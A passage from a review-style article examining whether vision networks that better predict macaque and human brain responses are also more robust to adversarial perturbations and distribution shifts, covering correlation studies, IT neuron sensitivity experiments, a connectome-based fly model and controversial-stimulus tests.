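Networks that better predict recordings from macaque V1 tend to resist very weak adversarial attacks better. Two studies, of 30 and 40 networks, found a strong correlation, but a larger study that averaged over many neural benchmarks found hardly any. There is little direct evidence either way for image corruptions. These correlations don't show that predicting the brain makes a network robust, and VOneNets are a clear counterexample, because leaving out their noise barely changes how well they predict V1 but removes most of their resistance to attack.

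### Two studies of V1

An observation about 30 networks led Dapello and colleagues to build VOneNet. Three of the networks were adversarially trained, and most of the others were standard ImageNet models such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the responses of 102 V1 neurons each network's activity could explain. The 450 images they used showed textures and visual noise rather than objects.

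They then attacked the networks with PGD under three norms and averaged the accuracies. The attacks were very weak, with an ∞-norm budget of 1/1020, or a quarter of one brightness step. The correlations between V1 predictivity and accuracy under attack were:

| Comparison | Networks | Correlation | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All networks | 30 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Without the adversarially trained networks | 27 | 0.73 | 53% |
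| Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy | 30 | 0.94 | 88% |
| Attacks four times as large | 30 | 0.82 | 67% |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that the three adversarially trained networks don't produce the whole correlation. Dapello and colleagues point to the third row as evidence that clean accuracy doesn't explain it either. That is reasonable, but adversarially trained networks keep nearly all of their clean accuracy under such weak attacks, so dividing by clean accuracy moves them further from the rest and gives them more influence. They also strongly influence the correlation in the last row, because the larger attacks left little difference among the other 27 networks.

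*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) found a similar correlation of 0.77 across 40 networks. It used different recordings, of 166 V1 neurons responding to 6,250 images, so the result doesn't depend on one set of neurons. However, 14 of the 40 networks had some form of training against attacks.

They also compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. In both cases, the adversarially trained version predicted V1 responses better. This is good evidence that adversarial training makes a network more like V1, but it doesn't show that making a network more like V1 would make it robust.

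One possible link is spatial frequency. Kong and colleagues showed the networks striped patches, found which frequency each unit preferred, and scored how closely the spread of preferences matched that of macaque V1 cells. This score had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy under attack and 0.66 with V1 predictivity. A partial correlation can separate the three quantities. It estimates how strongly brain-likeness $B$ and robustness $R$ are related among networks with the same value of a third quantity $A$:

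$$r_{BR\cdot A} = \frac{r_{BR} - r_{BA}\,r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BA}^2)(1-r_{RA}^2)}}$$

If we hold the frequency score constant, the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness falls only from 0.77 to about 0.65. If we hold V1 predictivity constant instead, the correlation between the frequency score and robustness falls from 0.54 to 0.07. V1 predictivity therefore reflects something relevant to robustness that this frequency score doesn't measure.

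### A larger sample and many more benchmarks

Hoak and colleagues compared 144 networks from the Brain-Score library on 105 benchmarks and attacked them with AutoAttack. (Their sample has no VOneNets, because AutoAttack didn't run on them.) For each network they averaged the neural, behavioural and engineering benchmarks separately. The table shows how much of the variance in robust accuracy each average explained:

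| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The neural figure of 9.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, far below the 0.85 and 0.77 in the V1 studies. Larger perturbations can't explain the gap, since the smallest budget is the same 1/1020 that Dapello and colleagues used. At that budget, accuracy on engineering tests such as ImageNet and ImageNet-C predicts adversarial robustness better than similarity to the brain does. At 1/255, none of the three relationships is statistically significant.

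Every category of benchmark contained some that correlated positively with robustness and some that correlated negatively. Among the neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT had the strongest positive correlations at the two smaller budgets. At 1/255, the strongest positive correlation was for a benchmark that tests how well a network predicts V2 responses to natural-looking textures. In an earlier version of the study, with 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues also singled out V1 responses to these textures. Benchmarks based on fMRI typically had the most negative correlations.

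This partly reconciles the studies. The V1 texture benchmark appears to use the same recordings as the 2020 study, so Dapello and colleagues had happened to choose one of the benchmarks most closely related to robustness. The neural average also includes more than 20 tuning properties of V1, such as preferred orientation and receptive-field size, along with benchmarks for V2, V4 and IT. If $k$ benchmarks with equal spread have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with robustness and $\bar\rho$ with one another, the correlation between their average and robustness is

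$$r_{\text{avg}} = \bar r \,\Big/ \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging benchmarks can easily hide a strong relationship between one of them and robustness. Suppose that one of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8 with robustness, the other nine have none, and the benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.2. Their average then has a correlation of only 0.15 with robustness and explains about 2% of its variance.

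Dilution doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The colour scale for Hoak and colleagues' individual benchmark correlations ends at ±0.4. If no correlation lies outside that range, even the best benchmark explains only about 16% of the variation in the networks' ranks. Part of the difference may arise because the larger sample includes transformers and self-supervised networks, whose robustness may vary for reasons unrelated to V1. Hoak and colleagues' use of rank correlations for the individual benchmarks may also contribute, because these limit the influence of a few exceptionally robust networks.

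### What about corruptions and natural shifts?

No study seems to have compared neural predictivity with accuracy on ImageNet-C or ObjectNet across a large and varied set of networks. ObjectNet contains photos of household objects at odd angles and in odd places. The lack of such a study is surprising because Brain-Score lists both tests among its engineering benchmarks, so researchers could make the comparison with little new computation.

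The available evidence is indirect and mixed. Safarani and colleagues found that networks that were better at predicting V1 responses also coped better with corruptions, but all of those networks had trained on the same V1 data. The 2020 results of Dapello and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the other 27, but the one they tested on ImageNet-C did worse than a plain ResNet50. The noise-trained network did far better than both, although it predicted V1 less well than all three adversarially trained networks.

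The conclusion changes if we account for the adversarially trained network's low clean accuracy. On the same kind of assumed line as before, the network should score about 25% on corrupted images. It scores 32.3%, an effective robustness of about 7 points. A good match to V1 could therefore go with both higher effective robustness and lower accuracy on corrupted images.

For natural shifts, the largest comparison comes from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They measured how closely 594 vision models matched human fMRI responses to photographs. Instead of fitting a regression, they used a similarity measure that checks whether a model and a brain region treat the same pairs of images as alike. The correlations between brain similarity and accuracy were:

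| Test set | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, same collection procedure) | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool most models) | 0.46 |

Brain similarity is no more closely related to accuracy on the shifted images than to accuracy on the ordinary ones. Models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on the other sets too, so ordinary accuracy could account for nearly all of these correlations. If accuracy on ImageNet and on the sketches correlated at 0.9, for example, the partial correlation between brain similarity and sketch accuracy, controlling for ImageNet accuracy, would be 0.14. The same assumption for ImageNet-A gives −0.05. Shen and colleagues were studying whether better models become more brain-like, and their correlations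 aren't evidence that brain-like models are more robust than other models with the same ordinary accuracy.

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) did control for ImageNet accuracy, but compared models with human judgements instead of brain activity. About 1,200 people had made more than 425,000 judgements of how similar pairs of pictures were. Among 491 models, those whose internal similarities better matched these judgements did better on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. This is the best evidence that some form of human-likeness correlates with robustness to natural shifts. Neural predictivity may not, since neural and behavioural scores often don't match.

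The closest study to a direct test with brain data is a conference poster, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The study examined how the effective robustness of 70 ImageNet-trained models related to their similarity to human fMRI responses. For shifts involving texture, effective robustness consistently correlated with similarity to early visual areas (V1 and V2), whether participants had seen natural or synthetic images. In V4 and IT, the correlation appeared only with responses to synthetic images.

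The abstract gives no coefficients, so the strength of the correlations is hard to judge. With four brain areas, two kinds of image and several robustness tests, some correlations could appear by chance, though a consistent pattern in the early areas makes this less likely there.

The results for V4 and IT may depend on the images used. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that many models approach the highest attainable score when they predict macaque V4 responses to naturalistic images, but do much worse with synthetic ones. If nearly all models score about equally well on natural images, the small differences between them are of little use for predicting robustness. Synthetic images leave more room for differences. This explanation is tentative because Choksi and colleagues measured similarity in human fMRI, not the prediction of single neurons.

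### Brain-likeness is not a single quantity

Any correlation between robustness and "brain-likeness" depends on which brain-likeness score researchers use. Ahlert and colleagues compared 69 alignment metrics across 80 models and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between metrics. Behavioural metrics mostly correlated well with one another, especially when they came from the same experiment. Neural and behavioural metrics correlated weakly and sometimes negatively, so a network can make humanlike errors while predicting neurons poorly.

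Two behavioural measures from outside Brain-Score also gave puzzling results. The first measures how well a model predicts which of three pictures people will pick as the odd one out. It correlated more strongly with the V1 metrics than with IT or other behavioural metrics. The second compares the parts of an image that people and models rely on, and it did not correlate significantly with anything else. Only 42 models had results on all of these metrics, so moderate correlations could have gone undetected.

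The way researchers combine the metrics matters too. Brain-Score takes a plain average, but Ahlert and colleagues ranked the models on each metric and averaged the ranks. The new overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original. If robustness had a rank correlation of 0.5 with one of these rankings, its correlation with the other could mathematically be anything from about −0.5 to almost 1. A study that reports a link with "average alignment" should therefore show that the link holds under a different way of averaging.

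### Accuracy can create a link or hide one

More accurate networks tend to do better on distorted images and under very weak attacks, because they start from a higher level. If they also resemble the brain more, brain-likeness and robustness will correlate even when neither affects the other. But the relationship between accuracy and brain-likeness has no fixed sign:

- *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* found a correlation of 0.90 between Brain-Score and ImageNet accuracy among models below 70% accuracy, and no significant correlation above that.
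- *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* tested 135 networks on recordings from macaque IT and found that predictions got worse as ImageNet accuracy rose.
- *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared how strongly brain and network activity favour one category over another, image by image. Among 43 networks, the more accurate ones were less similar to macaque V4 and IT.

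The flat stretch above 70% accuracy in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) shows that a relationship can be strong across weak and strong models together but absent among the strong ones. The decline in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) can instead hide a real link between brain-likeness and robustness. Suppose that brain-likeness correlates with accuracy at −0.4, robustness correlates with accuracy at 0.6, and brain-likeness and robustness are uncorrelated. Their partial correlation, controlling for accuracy, is then 0.33, so among equally accurate networks the more brain-like ones would tend to be more robust. The negative trend in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* could hide a link in the same way.

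Controlling for accuracy is therefore essential, whether the raw correlation is positive or negative. Sucholutsky and Griffiths did this with partial correlations, and Choksi and colleagues did it with effective robustness. Hoak and colleagues instead compared brain scores directly with accuracy under attack.

### Related models, narrow ranges and clusters

Statistical tests usually treat every network as an independent observation, but many networks are closely related. In one of Ahlert and colleagues' comparisons, 25 of the 42 models are variants of three designs. Related models tend to have similar brain scores and similar robustness, so adding more of them makes a correlation look more certain than it is.

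In the 2020 study, the uncertainty around the correlation of 0.73 depends on how independent the networks are. If all 27 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.48 to 0.87. If each of the eight architecture families that Dapello and colleagues name counted as only one observation, it would run from 0.05 to 0.95. The right interval lies somewhere in between, since networks in the same family do differ.

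A narrow range of models has the opposite effect and weakens a correlation. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, and a selection of models shrinks the spread of brain scores to a fraction $u$ of its original size, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.85$ and $u = 0.66$, this gives 0.73. The narrower range of V1 scores could therefore explain the entire drop that Dapello and colleagues saw when they removed the adversarially trained networks, with no change in the underlying relationship.

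Robust accuracy can also have too narrow a range. At a budget of 1/255, most ordinary networks get almost nothing right, so there are almost no differences in robustness for their brain scores to predict. This probably contributes to the decline in Hoak and colleagues' figures as the budget grows.

The same problem limits *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained networks confidently labelled as different things. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

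Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues correlated two measures of this agreement with each network's size, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. But with 17 networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before correction for multiple tests, and all 17 came from near the top of a robustness leaderboard. The study is good evidence that robust networks can still categorize images very differently from people, but it can't show whether they are more humanlike than ordinary networks.

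Clusters cause a different problem. Suppose that a sample contains ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and that the second group scores higher on both V1 predictivity and robustness. The whole sample will show a correlation even if there is none within either group. If a share $p$ of the networks is in the second group, and the groups' averages differ by $d$ within-group standard deviations on both measures, the overall correlation is

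$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{1 + p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

In Kong and colleagues' sample, 14 of 40 networks had robust training, so $p = 0.35$. A gap of three standard deviations between the groups would give a correlation of 0.67, and a gap of four would give 0.78, about what they found. Their correlation could therefore come entirely from the difference between groups, though this calculation doesn't show that it does. The 2020 study is stronger on this point because it reports the correlation without the adversarially trained networks.

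When Hoak and colleagues arranged the 144 networks by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight group, while the others were widely scattered. They take this as strong support for the idea that particular kinds of alignment bring robustness. But shared adversarial training could produce the same pattern by making networks both robust and similar to one another.

Comparing networks that differ only in their training avoids some of these problems. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the most brain-like profile among ResNet-50s with different training objectives. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, align better with human fMRI than the standard version. In Hoak and colleagues' mixed sample, however, fMRI benchmarks had the most negative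 correlations with robustness. Different recordings and scoring methods may explain part of this conflict. The conflict also shows that a correlation across unrelated networks may reveal little about the effect of changing one of them.

### Different networks can reach the same score

Very different networks can score well on neural predictivity because the regression used to measure it can reweight each network's units freely. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared nine computer-vision networks and found that all nine predicted human IT well after training and reweighting. When scores are this close, small differences between models may have little to do with what makes a network robust.

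One network can even have quite different scores without much change in its behaviour. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from trained vision transformers and altered their weights in small steps:

1. They looked for directions in which the weights could change with almost no effect on the network's outputs.
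2. They moved the weights along these directions so as to raise, or lower, the fit to recordings from macaque IT.
3. They corrected any drift in the outputs and repeated the process.

The IT score of the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, although at least 94% of the image labels stayed the same. That range of 0.10 is wider than the spread of about 0.075 across seven architectures. It shrank to 0.039 on images and recording sites not used in the search, so some of the change was specific to the data that guided the search. The smaller range is still about half the spread between architectures.

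Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for extreme scores, and ordinary training may rarely produce networks whose scores differ so much. Still, their result shows that small differences in IT predictivity needn't reflect differences in design or clean accuracy. They matched the outputs on unattacked images, so the high-scoring and low-scoring versions could still differ in robustness. Attacking both would test whether raising the score improves robustness when architecture and clean accuracy are held nearly constant.

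The standard VOneBlock explains 37.5% of the variance in V1 responses, in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained networks. According to Dapello and colleagues, VOneNets with and without neural noise explain very similar shares of this variance. Yet without noise, the gain in robustness to attacks is only a small fraction of what it is with noise. If V1 predictivity determined robustness, the two versions should have been about equally hard to fool.

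The score doesn't reflect this difference because it compares a network with each neuron's average response, and the VOneBlock's noise averages to zero. A benchmark that also compared the variability of the responses could distinguish the two versions.

Predictivity is also a poor measure of how steeply a network's responses change around each image. Two networks can respond identically to all 450 pictures in a benchmark and still respond very differently when an attacker slightly alters one of those pictures. To measure this steepness, the property that matters for adversarial robustness, experimenters would also have to record neurons' responses to the altered pictures.

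## Are brains themselves robust, and are robust networks brain-like?

In recordings from macaque IT, neurons were about as sensitive to small image changes as the units of adversarially trained networks. People's reports of what they see are more stable, but suitable perturbations can change them too. Adversarially trained networks share some of these sensitivities with primates, but they divide images into categories quite differently from people.

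### Attacking neurons in IT

White-box attacks need gradients, and nobody can compute a gradient through a monkey's brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked a model of the neurons instead and improved the model over six days of recording from one macaque:

1. They took an adversarially trained ResNet50 and gave it one output for each of 21 recording sites in IT. A site is an electrode that can pick up several neighbouring neurons.
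2. For each site and image, they ran PGD on the model to find the small change that should raise or lower the site's response the most.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and altered images for 100 milliseconds each and counted spikes.
4. They retrained the whole model on these responses and repeated the process the next day with new images.

By the sixth day, the smallest perturbations moved the responses 2.7 times as far as on the second day.

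They defined the sensitivity of site $i$ as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to different clean images. A sensitivity of 1 means that a slight change to one picture moves the response about as far as it normally strays from its average when the picture changes completely. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ also removes the units, so the same formula works for spikes and for the activity of a network's units.

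In a standard ResNet50's last layer before the classifier, perturbations changed unit responses by more than ten standard deviations on average. The IT sites were roughly a tenth as sensitive. Two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The perturbations were tiny. A perturbation of $\varepsilon = 1$ in the 2-norm is smaller than the change from turning one black pixel white ($\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$). Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, it changes each value by two thirds of a brightness step. Fifty people tried to tell whether two images shown in succession were identical, and at this perturbation size they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

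The neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher than measured, because the attacks on IT relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and 100 random starts. Neural responses vary at random between showings of the same image. To avoid mistaking this noise for sensitivity, Guo and colleagues counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted.

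The experiment may also favour the networks because its clean images came from ImageNet's training set, so the robust networks had probably learned to resist attacks on these same images. The recordings cover only 21 sites in one animal. The result is good evidence that IT neurons are not dramatically more robust than the best artificial units, but weaker evidence that they are less robust.

Small perturbations could even override a site's preference for certain objects. For 17 sites, the researchers took pictures from the ImageNet category that drove the site least and altered them to raise its response. An average perturbation budget of 4.0 was enough to match the response to the site's preferred category. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. Most of these pictures did not look like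 the preferred category. A neuron's preferred category therefore describes its responses to ordinary pictures but not to slightly altered ones.

### Can behaviour be robust if neurons are not?

Guo and colleagues (2022) offer two explanations for the apparent conflict with everyday experience. Primate object recognition may be less robust than researchers assume. Alternatively, the population of IT neurons, or a later area that reads it, may correct the errors of individual neurons.

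Simple averaging could provide some correction. Suppose that a later area averages $N$ neurons, and that the response of neuron $i$ changes fastest when the image moves along its gradient $g_i$. If every gradient has length $g$, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move one neuron by about $g\varepsilon$. It can move the average by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\Big\| = \frac{g\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{N}}$$

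if the gradients are at right angles to one another. With 100 neurons, the average is ten times harder to move than a single neuron, while a signal that all of them share survives in full. If the gradients all point the same way, averaging gives no protection. It also wouldn't by itself make a brain more robust than a network, because a network's final layer combines many units too.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested how well image changes can steer several sites at once. They typically recorded from ten IT sites at a time in three macaques and again used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the model. For each experiment they chose a target pattern, such as raising one site's activity while leaving the others unchanged, and computed a separate perturbation for every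 picture. Joint activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about 2.6 times as far as in unintended ones. For comparison, a site's responses to ordinary pictures span about four standard deviations. In one demonstration, they reproduced the MIT logo in the activity of six sites, one column at a time.

This selectivity supports the averaging argument, since no image change could move one site alone if all the sites had the same gradient. But an attacker who knew which combination of neurons the next area reads could also target that combination. The experiment can't settle which matters more, because IT has around ten million neurons and the researchers didn't test what the animals perceived. They judged by eye that the image changes were nearly imperceptible. Their method limited side effects on the other sites rather than the size of the image change, so the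 result can't be placed on the $\varepsilon$ scale.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tests human behaviour directly. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Some pictures had perturbations computed on a standard ResNet50, and others had perturbations from adversarially trained ones. At a perturbation budget of 30, the standard network's perturbations hardly affected people's answers, while those from a robust network changed about 90% of the answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

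The two sets of results fit on one scale:

| Budget (2-norm) | Average change per value, in brightness steps | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | IT responses shift; people can't detect the change |
| 4 | 2.6 | Pictures from an IT site's least preferred category drive it like its favourite |
| 10 | 6.6 | The same pictures drive it well beyond its favourite |
| 30 | 20 | About 90% of people's category choices change |

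Behaviour is therefore more robust than single neurons, but not completely robust. To compare people with networks, Gaziv and colleagues applied the same perturbations to a second robust network, trained the same way from a different random start. People needed perturbations about twice as strong to make errors at the same rate. This probably overstates people's advantage, since the second network was much more like the attacked one than a person is.

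People's changed answers at a budget of 30 may not be errors. The perturbations often add recognizable parts of another animal, so "cat" may be a fair description of a picture that began as a dog. Guo and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work which found that a budget above 20 is enough to change people's answers by pasting in a small object. Gaziv and colleagues tested a simple alternative, blending in a photograph of the target category, and it had no effect at these budgets. But blending is weaker than pasting because it spreads the change over the whole picture. A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet pictures, which is about 130, but far larger than the budgets in most robustness tests.

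### Attacking a model of the fly's visual system

Researchers can compute exact gradients for a model built from an animal's connectome, a map of its neurons and synapses. FlyNet simulates the fruit fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections taken from the fly's connectome. Only 734 parameters remained to be set by training on motion detection. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) presented FlyNet with simulated objects flying toward it and trained a small classifier on the activity of its motion-detecting cells to decide whether each object would hit or miss.

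FlyNet performed well under noise, flicker, jitter and fog, but failed when the researchers optimized the texture on the object's surface to hide a coming collision. Two control networks had the same dynamics and connections between cell types, but not the connectome's detailed wiring. One had five times as many connections as FlyNet and the other had the same number. Both were more robust than FlyNet under every adversarial attack and most other disturbances.

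The detailed wiring evidently didn't protect the model, but FlyNet needs only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional motion network in the study. The control with equally few connections needed just as little computation, so this benefit may come from sparse wiring in general. That control also had 1.5 million trainable parameters to FlyNet's 734, and the researchers tested only one trained copy of each network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring.

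The attack had a counterpart in real animals. Flies, macaques and people are all subject to the reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern seems to reverse direction if its light and dark parts swap between frames. Fly motion detectors compare the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later:

$$g = \big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t) - C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle$$

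Here $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the brightness at an inner and an outer point, relative to the average of the whole image, and $\tau$ is the delay. If a light spot moves outward from $i$ to $j$, both values in the first product are positive, so $g$ is positive and signals an approaching object. If the spot turns dark on the way, the second value is negative, so $g$ is negative and signals a retreating object.

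The adversarial textures reversed the sign of $g$ in the same way. Garcia-Duran and colleagues then optimized a texture to minimize $g$ without using the network, and the model's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. They also found textures equally unlike the training set that restored correct answers, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure. The researchers didn't show the textures to living flies, but their prediction that flies would misjudge a collision is testable.

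### Evidence that robust networks are more brain-like

Perturbations from a robust network change people's judgements while those from a standard network don't, which suggests that robust networks are sensitive to more of the image changes that affect people. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment*, a conference abstract, reports similar evidence from neurons. It compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust one. Both predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well, but they differed dramatically in how well images designed with them could drive a neuron to a chosen response level. According to Reznik and colleagues, a 2026 paper from the same line of work found stronger control with adversarially trained models.

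Control, unlike prediction, depends on how steeply a model's responses change around each picture, so it is the more relevant test for adversarial robustness.

Videos provide another comparison. Successive frames trace a path through a network's activity, and one can measure how sharply it bends. If $v_t$ is the change in activity from frame $t-1$ to frame $t$, the curvature is the angle between successive changes:

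$$c_t = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

Earlier experiments found that human perception straightens natural videos, meaning that the path traced by successive frames bends less in perception than in the raw pixels. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) found that most adversarially trained classifiers also straighten videos in their late layers, while ordinary classifiers make the path more curved. Networks trained to handle common corruptions didn't straighten videos. V1-like stages straightened them early in a network, but the effect didn't reliably last into later layers. So on this measure, adversarial training, which involves no biology, produces a more human-like result than copying V1.

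*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* trained a linear decoder to turn a person's fMRI responses into the list of numbers that CLIP assigns to the picture the person was viewing. It then tested whether the decoded numbers matched that picture better than any other. It did the same with FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP given further adversarial training. The table shows the versions trained at 4/255. The first column of figures compares which pictures get similar numbers from CLIP with which produce similar brain responses, without using the decoder. The other two show how often the right picture came first on a large set of everyday scenes (NSD) and on a small set of objects from categories absent from the decoder's training (GOD).

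| Version of CLIP | Similarity to fMRI | Right picture first, NSD | Right picture first, GOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.285 | 20% | 29% |
| FARE | 0.366 | 33% | 37% |
| TeCoA | 0.425 | 30% | 52% |

The first column makes it less likely that decoding improved only because the robust versions produce numbers that are easier to predict. The study has no version of CLIP with the same extra training but no attacks, so for TeCoA, which learns from labels, the extra training itself could also be a cause. This is not a concern for FARE, which trains the network to give attacked images the same numbers that standard CLIP gives the clean ones. Without attacks, standard CLIP would already meet that goal perfectly and would not change.

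The advantage also depends somewhat on the decoder. With a simpler regression method, all the NSD scores were much lower, though both robust versions still outperformed standard CLIP. On GOD, the FARE version in the table scored 6%, slightly below standard CLIP's 8%.

### Evidence against: the same task, different decisions

A network can resemble the brain in its overall activity and still use different information to decide what an object is. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* isolates the activity that matters for the decision. For a pair of categories, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the weighted sum of neural activity that best separates the two. For each picture, this sum gives a decision variable, which is high for a very car-like car and near the middle for an ambiguous one. They did the same for a network's units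 and correlated the two sets of values.

They calculated the correlation within each category. Across both categories together, any two accurate observers would agree, because both put cars at one end and planes at the other. Within the category of cars, agreement means that the two observers find the same cars easy and the same cars hard. The researchers also corrected the correlations for noise and averaged them over all pairs of eight categories:

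| Comparison | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| One monkey's V4 and IT with another's | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. The gap between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to show that the training made them less brain-like. The monkey data come from 100 neurons in each of two animals, so 0.57 is only a rough estimate of how well two brains agree. None of the images were perturbed, so this result doesn't conflict with the evidence that robust networks respond to small image changes more as primates do.

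### Images that split two robust classifiers

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether people and networks draw category boundaries in the same places. People and every good classifier will label a clear photograph of a lion "lion", whatever features they rely on, so their agreement shows only that they are all accurate. Controversial stimuli are images made so that two classifiers give different answers, so at most one of them can match a person's answer.

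In earlier work on small images, people tended to side with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. This favours robust networks, but it leaves open how closely they match people. Reznik and colleagues therefore set robust classifiers against each other. They used two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained at 4/255. For classifiers $\theta$ and $\phi$ and categories $A$ and $B$, such as lion and race car, they searched for an image $x$ that minimized

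$$-\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x)$$

where $f_\theta(A \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $\theta$ gives to category $A$. The sum is small only when one classifier is confident of $A$ and the other of $B$. Searching over individual pixels tends to produce patterns that people can't recognize, so they searched over the 130 numbers that control an image generator, whose pictures always contain something object-like. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it.

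People then chose between the two categories for each of the 1,008 images. The table shows how often different predictors matched an individual person's choice:

| Predictor | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Each classifier, on images made to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each classifier, on images made to split two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| Majority of the other people who saw the image | 85.0–86.8% |

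Even on images where all ten people agreed, the targeted classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so observer confusion doesn't explain the low figures.

However, part of the first row follows from the design. A person has to choose one of the two categories, so every choice agrees with one of the paired classifiers and contradicts the other. Because each classifier was used for the same number of images, the average of the four had to be 50%. The informative result is that all four were almost equally poor at predicting people's choices. If one of them had matched human judgement, it would have scored about 86%, according to Reznik and colleagues' simulation, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

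The second row has no such constraint and is the better measure of how far these classifiers are from people in general. The classifiers predict people's answers clearly better than chance, but much less well than other people's answers do. A person might also do worse on images designed against their own visual system, but nobody can run a search for such images on an individual person.

The results are compatible with robust networks responding to small image changes as people do. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs. The generated images can lie much farther away, where this training does not directly constrain the boundaries between categories.

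## Do biological priors still help models pretrained on very large datasets?

A prior here is anything designers build into a network or its training, such as a simulated retina. Most of the networks that gained robustness from biological priors were small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR, Tiny ImageNet or, at most, the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Current vision models learn from hundreds of millions or even billions of images, and hardly anyone has measured whether such priors make these larger models more robust. Foveation is the main exception, but so far it has mostly reduced the pixels and computation a model needs.

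### What models achieve without biology

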